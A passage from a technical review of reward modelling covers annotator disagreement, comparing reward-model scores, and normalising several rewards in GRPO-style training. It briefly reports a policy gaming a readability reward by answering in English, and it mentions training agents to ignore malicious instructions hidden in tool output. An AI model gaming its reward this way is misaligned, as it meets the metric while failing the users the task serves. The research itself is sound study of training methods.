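With no overlap, the model was barely better than chance at applying the helpfulness standard to harmful prompts, or the reverse. Mismatching a fifth of the comparisons achieved about three quarters of the gain from full randomisation and lowered accuracy on matching pairs by half a point. A developer may therefore need to mismatch only a modest share of the data. Full randomisation helped the simplest model less, raising its accuracy on mismatched pairs from 54.9% to 60.0%. The experiment compares two labelling standards rather than groups of people who disagree, so it shows how confounding affects a reward model but not how much real annotators differ.

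Reward models can differ because of the responses they were trained on, even when the same judge labelled all the data. In a second experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar labelled every pair with one formula that gave a quarter of the weight to truthfulness and three quarters to following instructions. Only the correlation between these two qualities varied across the training sets. They then tested the reward models on pairs where one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better. Accuracy was 64.5% when the qualities had been uncorrelated in training and 57.8% when the correlation had been 0.9. A developer who saw such a difference between two production models could easily mistakenly attribute it to the annotators.

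### Identified groups judging shared items

When annotators judge different things, knowing who they are isn't enough to tell whether reward models differ because of the annotators or the prompts. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024) records the backgrounds of 1,500 people from 75 countries, who rated responses from 21 language models. The models' rankings varied by region. One model ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall, and another ranked seven places lower among those in Asia. But participants wrote their own prompts, and their backgrounds partly predicted what they asked about. Kirk and colleagues point out that this confounds comparisons between groups, since a model may do badly with one group only because that group asks about subjects the model handles poorly. They also found that people's preferences differed even within clusters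 of nearly identical prompts, such as one asking whether God exists.

DICES comes much closer to a crossed design. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 Americans judge whether a chatbot's replies were safe in the same 350 conversations, all written to provoke bad behaviour, and dropped 19 of them for careless work. In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) then measured agreement within each demographic group and between that group and everyone else. On their scale, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

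| Group | Agreement within the group | Agreement with everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.187 | 0.175 |
| Women | 0.160 | 0.175 |
| Latine raters | 0.215 | 0.189 |
| White raters | 0.145 | 0.159 |
| White men | 0.218 | 0.173 |
| Asian women | 0.073 | 0.134 |

If these groups had sharply different standards, the first column would be much higher than the second. The largest gap in that direction is 0.045, for White men, who called conversations safe about three times as often as unsafe. Asian women agreed with raters outside their group more than with each other. Prabhakaran and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the demographic labels among the raters to check whether such gaps could be due to chance. Neither age nor gender had a significant effect on its own, but race did, and some combinations of race and gender had stronger effects. The agreement scores can look low when one answer is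 much more common than the other, though that affects both columns.

Another analysis used ratings of offensive social media comments by people from eight world regions. In six of the regions, people agreed with each other significantly more than with people from other regions. But agreement within a region never exceeded 0.143, so knowing a person's region would leave most of the disagreement unexplained.

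The DICES conversations also have labels from trust and safety experts, which makes them a closer match to a developer with both a specialist pool and a crowd. The experts' label differed from the crowd's majority label on 34% of conversations. On 30% the experts chose "unsafe" and the crowd chose "safe", and on only 4% it was the reverse. Both groups judged the same text, so unfamiliar prompts can't explain the gap. Careless mistakes would probably have been less one-sided. But these experts also write rating guidelines and oversee safety evaluations, so the gap could come from their values, their knowledge or their reading of the rules. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that separating sincere differences from rater error needs more work.

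### From group judgments to trained models

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) went further by training models on different groups' ratings. The 1,095 participants, recruited in the United States and Germany, rated responses from one pool of 1,761 prompt–response pairs about gender. Men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher on emotional awareness than White participants did. Members of the same group also disagreed a lot. Each group's agreement on toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44, on the same kind of scale as before.

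They then fine-tuned seven language models on equal numbers of ratings from each group, using direct preference optimization. In other runs, they varied how they collected and merged the ratings. The table shows how much each change affected the toxicity of the models' output, as scored by GPT-4o-mini.

| Change | Difference in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Training on everyone's ratings, compared with no training | 0.242 |
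| Majority vote, compared with keeping every rating | 0.084 |
| Two-point scale, compared with a five-point scale | 0.044 |
| Men's ratings, compared with women's | 0.035 |

The annotators' gender had a measurable effect, but it was slightly smaller than that of the rating scale and less than half that of taking a majority vote. Two developers could recruit identical groups of annotators and still get different models because of how they set up the task. Ali and colleagues didn't train reward models. Each person rated only five pairs, so the groups drew from the same pool of pairs without rating every one.

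A crossed study can also miss real differences if the responses are too alike. Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries for *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025). Each person saw 20 prompts, drawn at random from 60, and chose among four responses to each. The team had selected three of the four to express different values, such as religious tradition or secular reasoning. Preferences varied widely within every country. But when the team sampled four responses from an ordinary language model in the usual way, the set contained a traditional response only 15% of the time on average. When a set has no such response, the data can't distinguish people who would prefer one from people who wouldn't.

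Asking one model for four responses "that represent diverse values" raised the figure to 60%. Zhang and colleagues used this method to build Community Alignment, a dataset in which at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. Anthropic's dataset and PRISM have one annotator per prompt, so neither can be used to measure how much people disagree about the same comparison.

### Individuals vary more than groups

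Crossed data often shows large differences between individual annotators. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three annotators rated the same emoji translations of sentences. Differences in how generous the annotators were overall accounted for 29.1% of the variance among the random factors, and differences over particular items accounted for another 22.9%. Training reward models on comparisons largely removes the effect of overall generosity, because a generous annotator is generous to both responses, but differences over particular items remain and can change which response is preferred.

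A small group with a few unusual members can look like a group with unusual views. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) found no significant effect of gender on tweet labels once its statistical model accounted for differences between individual annotators and between tweets. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) found that the amount of disagreement about a text was by far the strongest predictor of whether a language model's label matched an annotator's, ahead of the annotator's gender, race and education.

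Methods that separate annotators by demographic group may therefore miss much of the disagreement. It's still unclear how much a developer's annotator pools disagree, since those pools also differ in training and instructions. Interpreting a gap between pools also requires a baseline. For example, the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers is hard to interpret without knowing how often two crowdworkers agree.

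### Two studies of finished reward models

In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) examined whose opinions seven open reward models reflect. Each model scored the possible answers to survey questions, and Elle converted the scores into probabilities and compared them with how different groups of people had answered. For PRISM participants as a whole, the match ranged from 0.732 to 0.930 across the models, where 1 is a perfect match. The choice of model affected the match more than the choice of group did.

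The order of the groups was more stable. In a set of American opinion surveys, the models' rankings of groups had an average correlation of 0.67, and the models matched people from the South and people with less formal education best. The rankings were very consistent for income groups (0.91) but much less so for ethnic groups (0.3).

The audit compares the models with different groups of people on the same questions, but it doesn't vary the annotators who supplied the training data. The seven models differ in their base models, prompts and annotators, so a poor match with some group doesn't show that the annotator pool left that group out. The stable order doesn't rule out an effect of annotators either, because three of the seven models came from the same project, OpenAssistant. The match also depends on the size of a model's scores, not just on how it ranks the answers.

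*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) instead varied the text and kept the original preference labels. It used published rules to translate the prompts and responses in 1,843 RewardBench comparisons into African American Language, a variety of English spoken by Black people in the United States and Canada. All 17 reward models were less accurate on the translated text, by four points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. When a user asked for a partner's phone PIN, one model correctly scored a refusal above a response that revealed the PIN, but after translation it scored the refusal lower.

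The labels never changed, so new annotators can't have caused the drop. The drop is an error in the reward models, as long as the better response stays better after translation. That assumption seems safe for the phone PIN example but less so for matters of style, and no speakers of the dialect rejudged the translated pairs in the study.

The translations may also have been unfamiliar for reasons other than dialect. Speakers had rated text from one of the translation tools about 3 out of 5 for naturalness. When Mire and colleagues compared the scores of the two versions of each response, all 17 models favoured the mainstream version. On 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, only six models did so, while nine favoured African American Language and two showed no clear preference. The drop in accuracy is therefore good evidence that changing the text causes errors, but weaker evidence that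 the models penalise the dialect as people write it.

### Labels from a single annotator

When only one annotator judges each comparison, the recorded label can be the same whether annotators would split 55–45 or all agree. A reward model can still estimate the split by learning from many similar comparisons, as Anthropic's well-calibrated helpfulness models did, but this is harder when the data contains few similar cases.

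Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested a widely used OpenAssistant reward model on 150 pairs of responses in *Beyond the Binary*. For each pair, three annotators estimated how many of ten people would prefer each response, and the team compared their average estimate with the model's prediction.

| Type of prompt | Correlation, all datasets | Correlation, unfamiliar datasets only |
|---|---|---|
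| One correct answer | 0.802 | 0.694 |
| Several valid answers | 0.572 | 0.251 |

The model's confidence poorly predicted how people would divide on subjective prompts, especially unfamiliar ones. Even when such a model scores one response much higher than another, most of its annotators may not prefer that response. Two reward models could therefore appear to reflect sharply conflicting values when both groups of annotators are split.

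Padmakumar and colleagues retrained the model to leave a larger gap between the scores when ten simulated judgments from Llama 3 agreed, and a smaller one when they were divided. On unfamiliar subjective prompts, the correlation rose from 0.251 to 0.384. This suggests that information about disagreement helps, but it doesn't prove that single labels caused the problem, because they didn't compare models trained on one and on several human judgments per pair. The figures for unfamiliar datasets also come from only 10 pairs with one correct answer and 34 with several.

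### How much crossed data a developer needs

None of these studies trained reward models on two human groups' judgments of the same comparisons and then repeated this with a second set of prompts. There is evidence from DICES and the work by Ali and colleagues that some differences in judgment come from who the annotators are, and from the dialect study that some errors come from the text. The developer still has to measure how much each factor contributes to the gap between two particular reward models.

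A small crossed sample can detect only large effects. With 200 independent judgments in each of the four cells and preferences near 50%, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points for the difference between two groups on one set of prompts, and about 14 points for the change in that difference from one set of prompts to the other. A sample of this size would be enough to tell the three rows of the invented table apart, but an effect as small as most of the demographic effects would be easy to miss.

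Judgments from the same person aren't independent, which widens these margins. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) collected 140 judgments for each of 18 comparisons between models that write stories. In 12 of the comparisons, votes varied more between annotators than between pairs of stories. After the analysis accounted for this, only five of the 18 results clearly differed from an even split. A developer with a fixed budget would usually learn more about a group by recruiting more of its members than by asking the same few people to judge more pairs.

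## Whether scores from different reward models can be compared in size

A developer who adds two reward models' scores treats a point from one as equal to a point from the other. Pairwise training makes this hard to justify for two reasons. First, it doesn't determine the prompt offset, the constant added to the scores of all responses to a prompt. Second, the difference between two responses' scores measures how consistently annotators chose the first over the second, but a developer usually wants to know how much better one response is than the other.

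### What one point of score measures

Under the Bradley–Terry model, if a share p of annotators prefer response A to response B, the best-fitting gap between the scores is

r(x, A) − r(x, B) = log(p / (1 − p))

Suppose 95% of one annotator pool prefer A to B, while 70% of another prefer B to A. An accurate reward model for the first pool scores A higher by log(0.95/0.05), or 2.94 points. An accurate model for the second pool scores B higher by log(0.70/0.30), or 0.85 points. In the unweighted sum, A scores 2.10 points higher because the first pool's preference counts about 3.5 times as much as the second's. Nobody chose this weighting, which comes entirely from how much the members of each pool agreed.

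The 70% figure could come from indifference, careless work or two groups with opposing views, but the gap is 0.85 points in every case.

Careless labeling alone can shrink a gap considerably. If a quarter of the first pool had clicked at random, the share choosing A would have fallen from 95% to about 84%, and the gap from 2.94 points to 1.64. Large gaps are also hard to estimate. Raising agreement from 95% to 99% adds 1.65 points to the gap, as much as raising it from 50% to 84%, so a few wrong labels on a nearly unanimous comparison can change the gap a lot.

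*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) describes the problem with a simple model of annotators. If d is the true difference in quality between two responses and c is the annotators' ability to detect it, they choose the better response with probability σ(c · d). Training on their choices can recover only the product c · d. In one example, where the quality of responses follows a normal distribution, annotators choose correctly 67.5% of the time. Doubling either their ability or the spread in quality raises this to 77.8%, so the choices alone can't show which of the two changed.

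Researchers who study consumer and transport choices have long faced this problem. *Experimental measurement of preferences in health care using best-worst scaling (BWS)* shows that a person's consistency scales every preference strength a model estimates for them. According to *Do labeled versus unlabeled treatments of alternatives' names influence stated choice outputs?*, researchers comparing several datasets typically set the scale of one to 1 and estimate the scales of the others relative to it.

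A developer could do the same by having both annotator pools judge some of the same comparisons. If the second pool's gaps were consistently 0.29 times the first pool's, multiplying its scores by 3.5 would put the two models on one scale. This assumes that both pools want the same thing and that the second is just less consistent in its judgments. If its members instead have weaker preferences, multiplying their scores exaggerates those preferences.

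### Agreement and importance

People can agree almost unanimously about trivial improvements. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) compares fixing an obvious spelling error with correcting dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone would choose the better response in both cases, so the Bradley–Terry model gives the two improvements about the same value.

There is a proof that no training method can always find the best available policy if its data shows only which response is better on each prompt. Suppose one policy is better on a medical prompt and another is better on a poetry prompt. A developer who cares more about medicine and a developer who cares more about poetry would record identical comparisons. The method therefore has to give both the same policy, which is wrong for one of them.

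Another of their theorems separates the offset from the scale. Two reward functions r₁ and r₂ rank all policies by average reward in the same order exactly when

r₁(x, y) = a · r₂(x, y) + b(x)

for some positive constant a. As with the KL-penalised policy, the offset b(x) doesn't affect which policy is best, but a has to be the same for every prompt. If a reward model exaggerates score differences on medical prompts and understates them on poetry, it can favour the wrong policy even though it ranks every pair of responses correctly.

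To measure importance directly, Whitfill and Slocum asked five people how much they would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one, for more than 25,000 pairs. This took roughly 6–10% longer than only choosing the better one. The training method then fits differences in reward to the stated amounts. In each of 401 small tests, two policies differed on only three prompts, so people could say which they preferred overall. Training on the amounts selected the preferred policy 90.3% of the time, compared with 83.3% for training on choices alone.

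The team also trained a full-sized policy with each method. On held-out pairs, the two policies favoured the preferred response about equally often (51.6% with amounts and 51.1% without). The gap widened to 56.7% against 52.8% when each pair was weighted by what people would pay, so using the amounts mainly helped on pairs where people would pay more.

Measuring preferences in money doesn't fully solve the problem of comparing annotator pools. The payments were hypothetical, and the researchers divided each person's amounts by that person's standard deviation. This is harmless for one person because it only changes a. Across people, it assumes that everyone has equally strong preferences overall. If specialists judged answers about poisons and crowdworkers judged recipes, the same step would make a typical difference between two answers about poisons count as much as a typical difference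 between two recipes.

### Replacing scores with quantiles

*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons to score 100 responses sampled from the reference policy for each of 10 prompts, then plotted each response's score against its rank among the responses to the same prompt. On most prompts, the points were far from the straight line they would follow if score rose in step with rank, and how far varied between prompts. The same difference in score can therefore move a response up many ranks on one prompt but only a few on another.

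They use "miscalibration" to mean this departure from the line, not a mismatch with people's choices. A reward model could predict those choices perfectly and still depart from the line, because Bradley–Terry scores aren't supposed to be ranks. Scores are hard to compare because the departure varies from prompt to prompt.

Their remedy is to replace each score with its quantile among the reference policy's responses to the same prompt:

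q(x, y) = P(r(x, y) > r(x, z)) + ½ · P(r(x, y) = r(x, z))

where z is a response drawn from the reference policy. A quantile of 0.8 means that the response beats 80% of what the reference policy would write. Any increasing transformation of a prompt's scores leaves the quantiles unchanged, so neither the prompt offset nor the scale has any effect. If ties are negligible, the reference policy's quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1 on every prompt and for every reward model.

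To estimate a new response's quantile, the developer samples K responses to the same prompt and counts how many score lower. The paper's error bound implies that with K = 100, there is a 95% probability that all the estimated quantiles for a prompt are within about 0.14 of their true values. Policies trained on the quantiles had better win rates for a given KL divergence than the alternatives on helpfulness and harmlessness, and similar ones on summarisation. A larger reward model trained on the same datasets judged the results. Each policy was trained on one reward at a time, so the experiments didn't test sums of quantiles.

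To see what effect such a sum can have, suppose the reference policy in the feverish toddler example gives only the three responses discussed earlier, with equal probability.

| Response | Helpfulness quantile | Safety quantile | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct dose, with warning signs | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| Dose ten times too high | 0.83 | 0.33 | 1.17 |
| Refusal, with advice to see a doctor | 0.17 | 0.83 | 1.00 |

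With quantiles, halving the safety scores no longer changes which response wins, but the winning response is the one with the overdose. The safety model scored the refusal 4.5 points above the other responses, and quantiles reduce this lead to 0.5. The helpfulness model scored the overdose half a point above the correct dose, and this lead becomes 0.33. Quantiles remove meaningless differences in scale, but they also remove any real information about how much better one response is than another. When all the responses to a prompt are about equally good, their quantiles still range from 0 to 1.

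### Matching scores to public votes

Another option is to adjust a reward model until it agrees with an outside measure. Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *CHARM*, use Chatbot Arena, the public voting site, which gives each language model an Elo rating based on its wins and losses. The expected win rate of a model rated d points above another is

P(win) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The Elo system is the Bradley–Terry model in different units, with one point of reward equal to about 174 Elo points. A reward model's average preference between two language models should then match the win rate that their Elo ratings imply. Zhu and colleagues found that reward models often overrated particular language models, especially ones trained on preferences.

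Their method corrects this in four steps:

1. Have an overrated language model and a reference model answer the same 20,000 prompts, and score all the responses.
2. Calculate the overrated model's average win rate according to the scores.
3. Find the constant Δ that makes this win rate match the Elo prediction when added to all the overrated model's scores.
4. Use the adjusted scores to decide which response wins each pair, and train the reward model further on these labels.

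For one widely used reward model, Skywork-Reward, the gap between the two win rates was 64% of the largest gap possible. The correction raised its accuracy on RM-Bench, a test in which the responses differ subtly, from 69.9% to 71.5%. Further training on the unadjusted labels had almost no effect. The average gain across five reward models was 0.74 points, but the model with the smallest initial mismatch became slightly less accurate.

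The mismatch also varied by prompt type, from 32% of the largest possible gap for mathematics and reasoning to 89% for factual questions. In the same experiment, calculating a separate Δ for each of six types instead of a single one raised accuracy from 71.4% to 72.3%.

CHARM doesn't determine the prompt offset, which cancels when the method compares two responses to the same prompt. One Δ doesn't determine the scale either, because two reward models could both match the win rate between one pair of language models and still disagree about how many points separate other responses. Matching win rates for several pairs at once could help. But the votes come from one annotator pool, the site's users, so adjusting a safety model to match them could remove the specialist judgments the developer wanted it for.

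### Choosing responses across prompts

Developers also use reward models to filter training data, for example by keeping the 30% of responses with the highest scores. This compares responses to different prompts, so the prompt offset matters. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) propose a test for this use in *Poolwise*. They score a large pool of responses to many prompts, keep a fixed share with the highest scores, and average the human ratings of the responses they kept. They separately report how often the reward model correctly ranks two responses to the same prompt.

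Their main experiment tests whether training can give the offset a useful meaning. It uses HelpSteer, a dataset in which annotators rated the helpfulness of individual responses from 0 to 4. For a prompt with n rated responses, let eⱼ be the reward model's score for response j minus its rating, and ē the average of these errors. The ordinary squared error splits into two parts:

(1/n) Σⱼ eⱼ² = (1/n) Σⱼ (eⱼ − ē)² + ē²

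The first part measures errors in the score differences between responses to the prompt. The second measures the error in the prompt's average score, which the offset affects. The researchers trained three versions of each reward model, with the same starting model, data order and number of updates. One version used both parts. Another used both parts but with the prompts' average ratings shuffled, so that each prompt's target was another prompt's average. The last version used only the first part.

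They trained on 5,239 prompts with four responses each, using five random seeds, and tested on 1,123 other prompts. The table shows how much higher people had rated the responses selected by the version with correct averages, at 30% retention.

| Model size | Gain over shuffled averages | Gain over no averages | Within-prompt accuracy, correct averages | Within-prompt accuracy, no averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
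| 0.6 billion parameters | 0.122 | 0.095 | 73.4% | 74.2% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 0.111 | 0.118 | 75.3% | 76.1% |

The gain was positive for every seed. At 1.7 billion parameters, it was 0.118 points (95% interval 0.072 to 0.160). The version that selected better responses across prompts was slightly worse at ranking responses to the same prompt. Ordinary reward model benchmarks test only within-prompt ranking, so a developer who used one to choose between the two versions would pick the worse one for filtering data.

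### What subtracting the prompt's average removes

Subtracting the offset made selection worse when Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested it on six reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each of 378 HelpSteer prompts, they sampled 12 reference responses from two small language models and subtracted their average score from the scores of the four rated responses. This doesn't change any ranking within a prompt, but it lowered the average rating of the selected responses for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points.

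Random selection would have given an average rating of 2.83, and selecting by raw scores gave between 3.20 and 3.33. Subtracting the average from the scores removed between about 14% and about three quarters of each reward model's advantage over random selection. It also moved selections from prompts where most responses were good towards prompts where most were bad. Two language models acting as judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, also did worse after the subtraction.

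The raw offsets must therefore have contained useful information, even though three of the six reward models had learned only from pairwise comparisons. One likely reason is that a reward model is a fine-tuned language model, so it can't assign a completely unrelated offset to each prompt. *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) found that a simple linear model could predict a language model's average reward on a prompt from a numerical summary of the prompt alone. The paper suggests that this is possible only because of how developers build reward models, since pairwise training doesn't require average rewards to be predictable from the prompt.

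How useful a prompt's average score is depends on the dataset. Differences between prompts account for about 26% of the variance in human ratings in HelpSteer, but almost none in its successor, HelpSteer2. The six reward models' scores varied a lot between prompts in both datasets. On HelpSteer2, differences between prompts accounted for 34–64% of the variance in their scores, yet one response's score had almost no correlation with the human rating of the other response to the same prompt. A high average score for a HelpSteer2 prompt is therefore weak evidence that people would rate another response to it highly. The two datasets have different raters, rating procedures and sources of responses, so it isn't clear why human ratings vary so much more between prompts in HelpSteer.

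Training on correct averages also helped with HelpSteer2 data. At 1.7 billion parameters, the version with correct averages gained 0.060 points over the version without averages and 0.180 over the Bradley–Terry version. Here it was also better than the other two rating-based versions at ranking responses to the same prompt, so the gain may not come only from better offsets.

Fixed score thresholds transferred poorly from HelpSteer to HelpSteer2. A threshold that kept 30% of responses on one half of HelpSteer kept 26–35% on the other half, but for five of the six models it kept 46–60% on HelpSteer2. A developer who sets a safety threshold on one set of prompts, as Meta did, can't assume it will be equally strict on another.

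Better selection hasn't yet led to a better policy. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained policies on data filtered by either raw or centred scores and found no clear difference between them, although the judges often changed their verdict when the order of the responses changed. *WildReward* (2026), a reward model designed to give comparable scores across prompts, selected responses with an average rating of 3.24, within the range of the six ordinary models.

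These results concern only comparisons across prompts, because the offset still cancels when a developer adds scores to choose between responses to the same prompt.

### When offset and scale matter

The table shows whether changing one reward model's prompt offset, or multiplying all its scores by a positive constant, can change the outcome.

| Use of the scores | Offset matters | Scale matters |
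|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n with one reward model | No | No |
| Ideal KL-penalised policy with one reward model | No | Yes, it acts like a change in β |
| Weighted sum, for responses to one prompt | No | Yes |
| Centred log-sigmoid sum | No, if the reference score has the same offset | Yes |
| Lower of two scores, or a fixed threshold | Yes | Yes |
| Sum of quantiles | No | No |
| Filtering across prompts by one model's scores | Yes | No |
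| Filtering across prompts by a weighted sum | Yes | Yes |

Setting the offset requires a common zero point. For a threshold or a minimum, this can be the score of a reference response to the same prompt, as in the centred log-sigmoid rule. A score of zero then means "as good as the reference", which is useful for deciding whether a response is acceptable for that prompt. It is less useful for filtering data, because the reference may be excellent on one prompt and terrible on another.

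Ratings of individual responses provide a zero point that applies across prompts. Eisenstein and colleagues note that reward models trained on labels for single responses have no undetermined offset, so developers can combine them without adjusting for it. The annotator pools still have to use the rating scale in the same way, since a strict pool may give a 3 to a response that a generous pool would give a 4.

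Sun and colleagues suggest comparing responses to different prompts, which links the offsets and leaves only one constant undetermined. Across six language models and two datasets, training on these comparisons produced better reward models than training on same-prompt comparisons. The benefit was largest when responses to the same prompt were very similar. However, the experiments used reward models instead of human annotators. A reward model can always compare two scores, but people may find it much harder to say whether a good poem is better than a correct answer about medicine.

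To compare the size of scores from different reward models, a developer can start by checking each model against fresh judgments from its own annotator pool. *WildReward* did something similar, using half of a set of benchmark comparisons to fit a multiplier and a constant that convert score differences into probabilities. On the other half, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 2.76 percentage points. If two models pass such a check, a one-point lead on either one means 73% agreement among that model's annotators.

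That still leaves the factor of 3.5 in the first example, because both of those reward models were already perfectly calibrated. To remove it, the developer needs information about how much each pool cares, such as stated payments, or must decide explicitly how much each pool's judgments should count. Giving both models the same spread of scores is also a decision about weights. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, warns that a reward with a large variance can dominate a sum even at a small weight, but that equalising the variances can remove the priority a developer meant to give correct answers.

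## Normalising several rewards during reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning algorithms usually rescale rewards before updating the policy. When there are several rewards, this rescaling can change how much each one affects the update, even if the weights the developer gave them stay the same.

Most research on the problem concerns group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024. It works as follows:

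1. Sample a group of responses to one prompt from the current policy.
2. Score each response.
3. Subtract the group's mean score from each score and divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the response's advantage.
4. Make responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

Scores of 1, 4, 7 and 4, for example, become advantages of −1.22, 0, 1.22 and 0. Subtracting the mean removes the prompt offset. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale, so scores of 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.4 give the same advantages.

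### Adding the rewards before normalising

Developers commonly add several rewards together and apply GRPO to the total, which doesn't put the rewards on a common scale. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) prove in *MO-GRPO* that, for uncorrelated rewards and a very large group, the correlation between one reward and the advantage is that reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total. If two such rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the advantage are 0.20 and 0.98, so the policy learns almost entirely from the second. For Llama 2, Meta also applied whitening after combining the scores.

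Different combinations of rewards can also produce the same training signal. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two responses, each scored on two pass-or-fail rewards for a total of 0, 1 or 2.

| Totals for the two responses | Advantages, rewards added first | Advantages, each reward normalised first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −1.41 and 1.41 |
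| 1 and 2, with one reward in common | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |

Liu and colleagues argue that a response should produce a stronger signal if it earns both rewards than if it earns only one. In this example, though, both methods favour the same response and differ only in how much weight they give the prompt relative to others in the batch.

Giving equal totals the same signal isn't always a mistake either. If the weights express the trade-off a developer wants, two responses with the same weighted total are equally good. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, show that normalising each reward separately replaces its weight wₖ with

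wₖ / σₖ(x)

where σₖ(x) is the standard deviation of reward k among the responses to prompt x. The less a reward varies on a prompt, the more each point of it counts there.

### Normalising each reward separately

Ichihara and colleagues' method, MO-GRPO, calculates an advantage for each reward and adds the advantages with equal weights. The advantage of response j is

Aⱼ = Σₖ (rₖⱼ − mean(rₖ)) / std(rₖ)

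where rₖⱼ is its score on reward k, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. Multiplying one reward by a positive constant no longer changes anything.

In one test, researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B to translate English into easily readable Japanese. One reward was BLEURT, a learned measure of translation quality, and the other was a readability score. GPT-4o-mini compared the trained model's translations with those from the original model.

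| Training | BLEURT | Readability | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50.0% |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

The policy trained with GRPO avoided difficult Japanese words by writing in English. The same thing happened with Chinese, where 68.7% of its outputs were not in Chinese, compared with 5.6% for MO-GRPO. Adding a large penalty for the wrong language reduced these figures to 1.2% for GRPO and 0.6% for MO-GRPO, with similar win rates of 71.5% and 74.0%. Fixing the reward therefore achieved most of what the new normalisation did.

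Another test combined a learned reward model with a reward for matching the length of a reference answer. GRPO raised a Qwen model's average reward-model score from 5.55 to 5.81 but lowered its length reward from 0.42 to 0.36. MO-GRPO finished at 5.51 and 0.44, close to the starting values. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the right outcome when two important rewards conflict, although it also means that training achieved very little.

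GDPO, which Liu and colleagues developed at NVIDIA, uses the same separate normalisation but allows different weights. It then normalises the combined advantages across the whole batch so that they don't grow as developers add rewards. On a tool-calling task, average accuracy over five runs was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and the share of outputs with the correct format was 80.7% with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. GRPO without the division by the standard deviation did worse, with 29.3% accuracy and no outputs in the correct format.

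They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems in at most 4,000 tokens. On problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, its accuracy was 55.4% before training, 50.2% after GRPO and 53.1% after GDPO. The share of responses over the limit fell from 85.6% to 2.1% with GRPO and 0.2% with GDPO. Halving the weight on the length reward hardly changed how often responses exceeded the limit. Giving the length reward only to correct answers had a much larger effect. With GDPO, this raised accuracy to 57.7%, although 12.3% of responses were too long. After this change, adjusting the weight had more predictable effects.

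Olaleye and colleagues compared GRPO and GDPO again on tool calling, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The rewards differed between rows, so figures are comparable only within a row.

| Rewards | Training reward, GRPO | Training reward, GDPO | Held-out accuracy, GRPO | Held-out accuracy, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.986 | 0.985 | 0.479 | 0.474 |
| Three | 1.013 | 1.089 | 0.397 | 0.446 |
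| Four | 1.116 | 1.257 | 0.519 | 0.516 |

GDPO reached a higher training reward than GRPO with three or four rewards. With four, the higher reward didn't improve accuracy on new prompts, but that result comes from only two runs per method. With three, GRPO's accuracy varied widely between runs.

Normalising each reward separately also failed to stop an easy reward from dominating training in Li and colleagues' experiments. With rewards for correctness and brevity, their 4-billion-parameter model solved 21.7% of problems within four attempts after training with MO-GRPO, no better than after training on the plain sum. It solved 63.4% when trained on correctness alone. Both rewards were pass-or-fail, so there was little difference in scale for normalisation to correct. In a group of four responses, for example, the standard deviation of such a reward is either 0.50 or 0.58, unless every response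 gets the same result.

### Accounting for correlation and progress

Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, keep the plain sum of the rewards but change what GRPO divides by:

Aⱼ = (Rⱼ − mean(R)) / (√(Σₖ Σₗ ρₖₗ) + ε)

R is the total reward, ρₖₗ is the correlation between rewards k and l within the group, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Two uncorrelated rewards give a denominator of about 1.41, and two perfectly correlated ones give 2.

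Hu and colleagues prove that within a single prompt, CorrGRPO's reward update has the same direction as GRPO's and differs only in size. A reward with a larger spread can therefore still dominate. CorrGRPO does change the balance between prompts. A 7-billion-parameter coding model trained with CorrGRPO solved 24.1% of held-out LeetCode problems, compared with 15.8% for GRPO and 16.2% for GDPO. One possible reason is that CorrGRPO's denominator doesn't shrink when the rewards barely differ, so the method usually doesn't magnify tiny differences.

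The team also trained agents to complete tasks while ignoring malicious instructions hidden in the output of their tools. On a separate benchmark, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 47.9% on a combined measure of usefulness and security when trained with CorrGRPO, compared with 31.4% with GRPO. The gain was much smaller for an 8-billion-parameter model, which scored 58.6% with CorrGRPO and 57.4% with GRPO.

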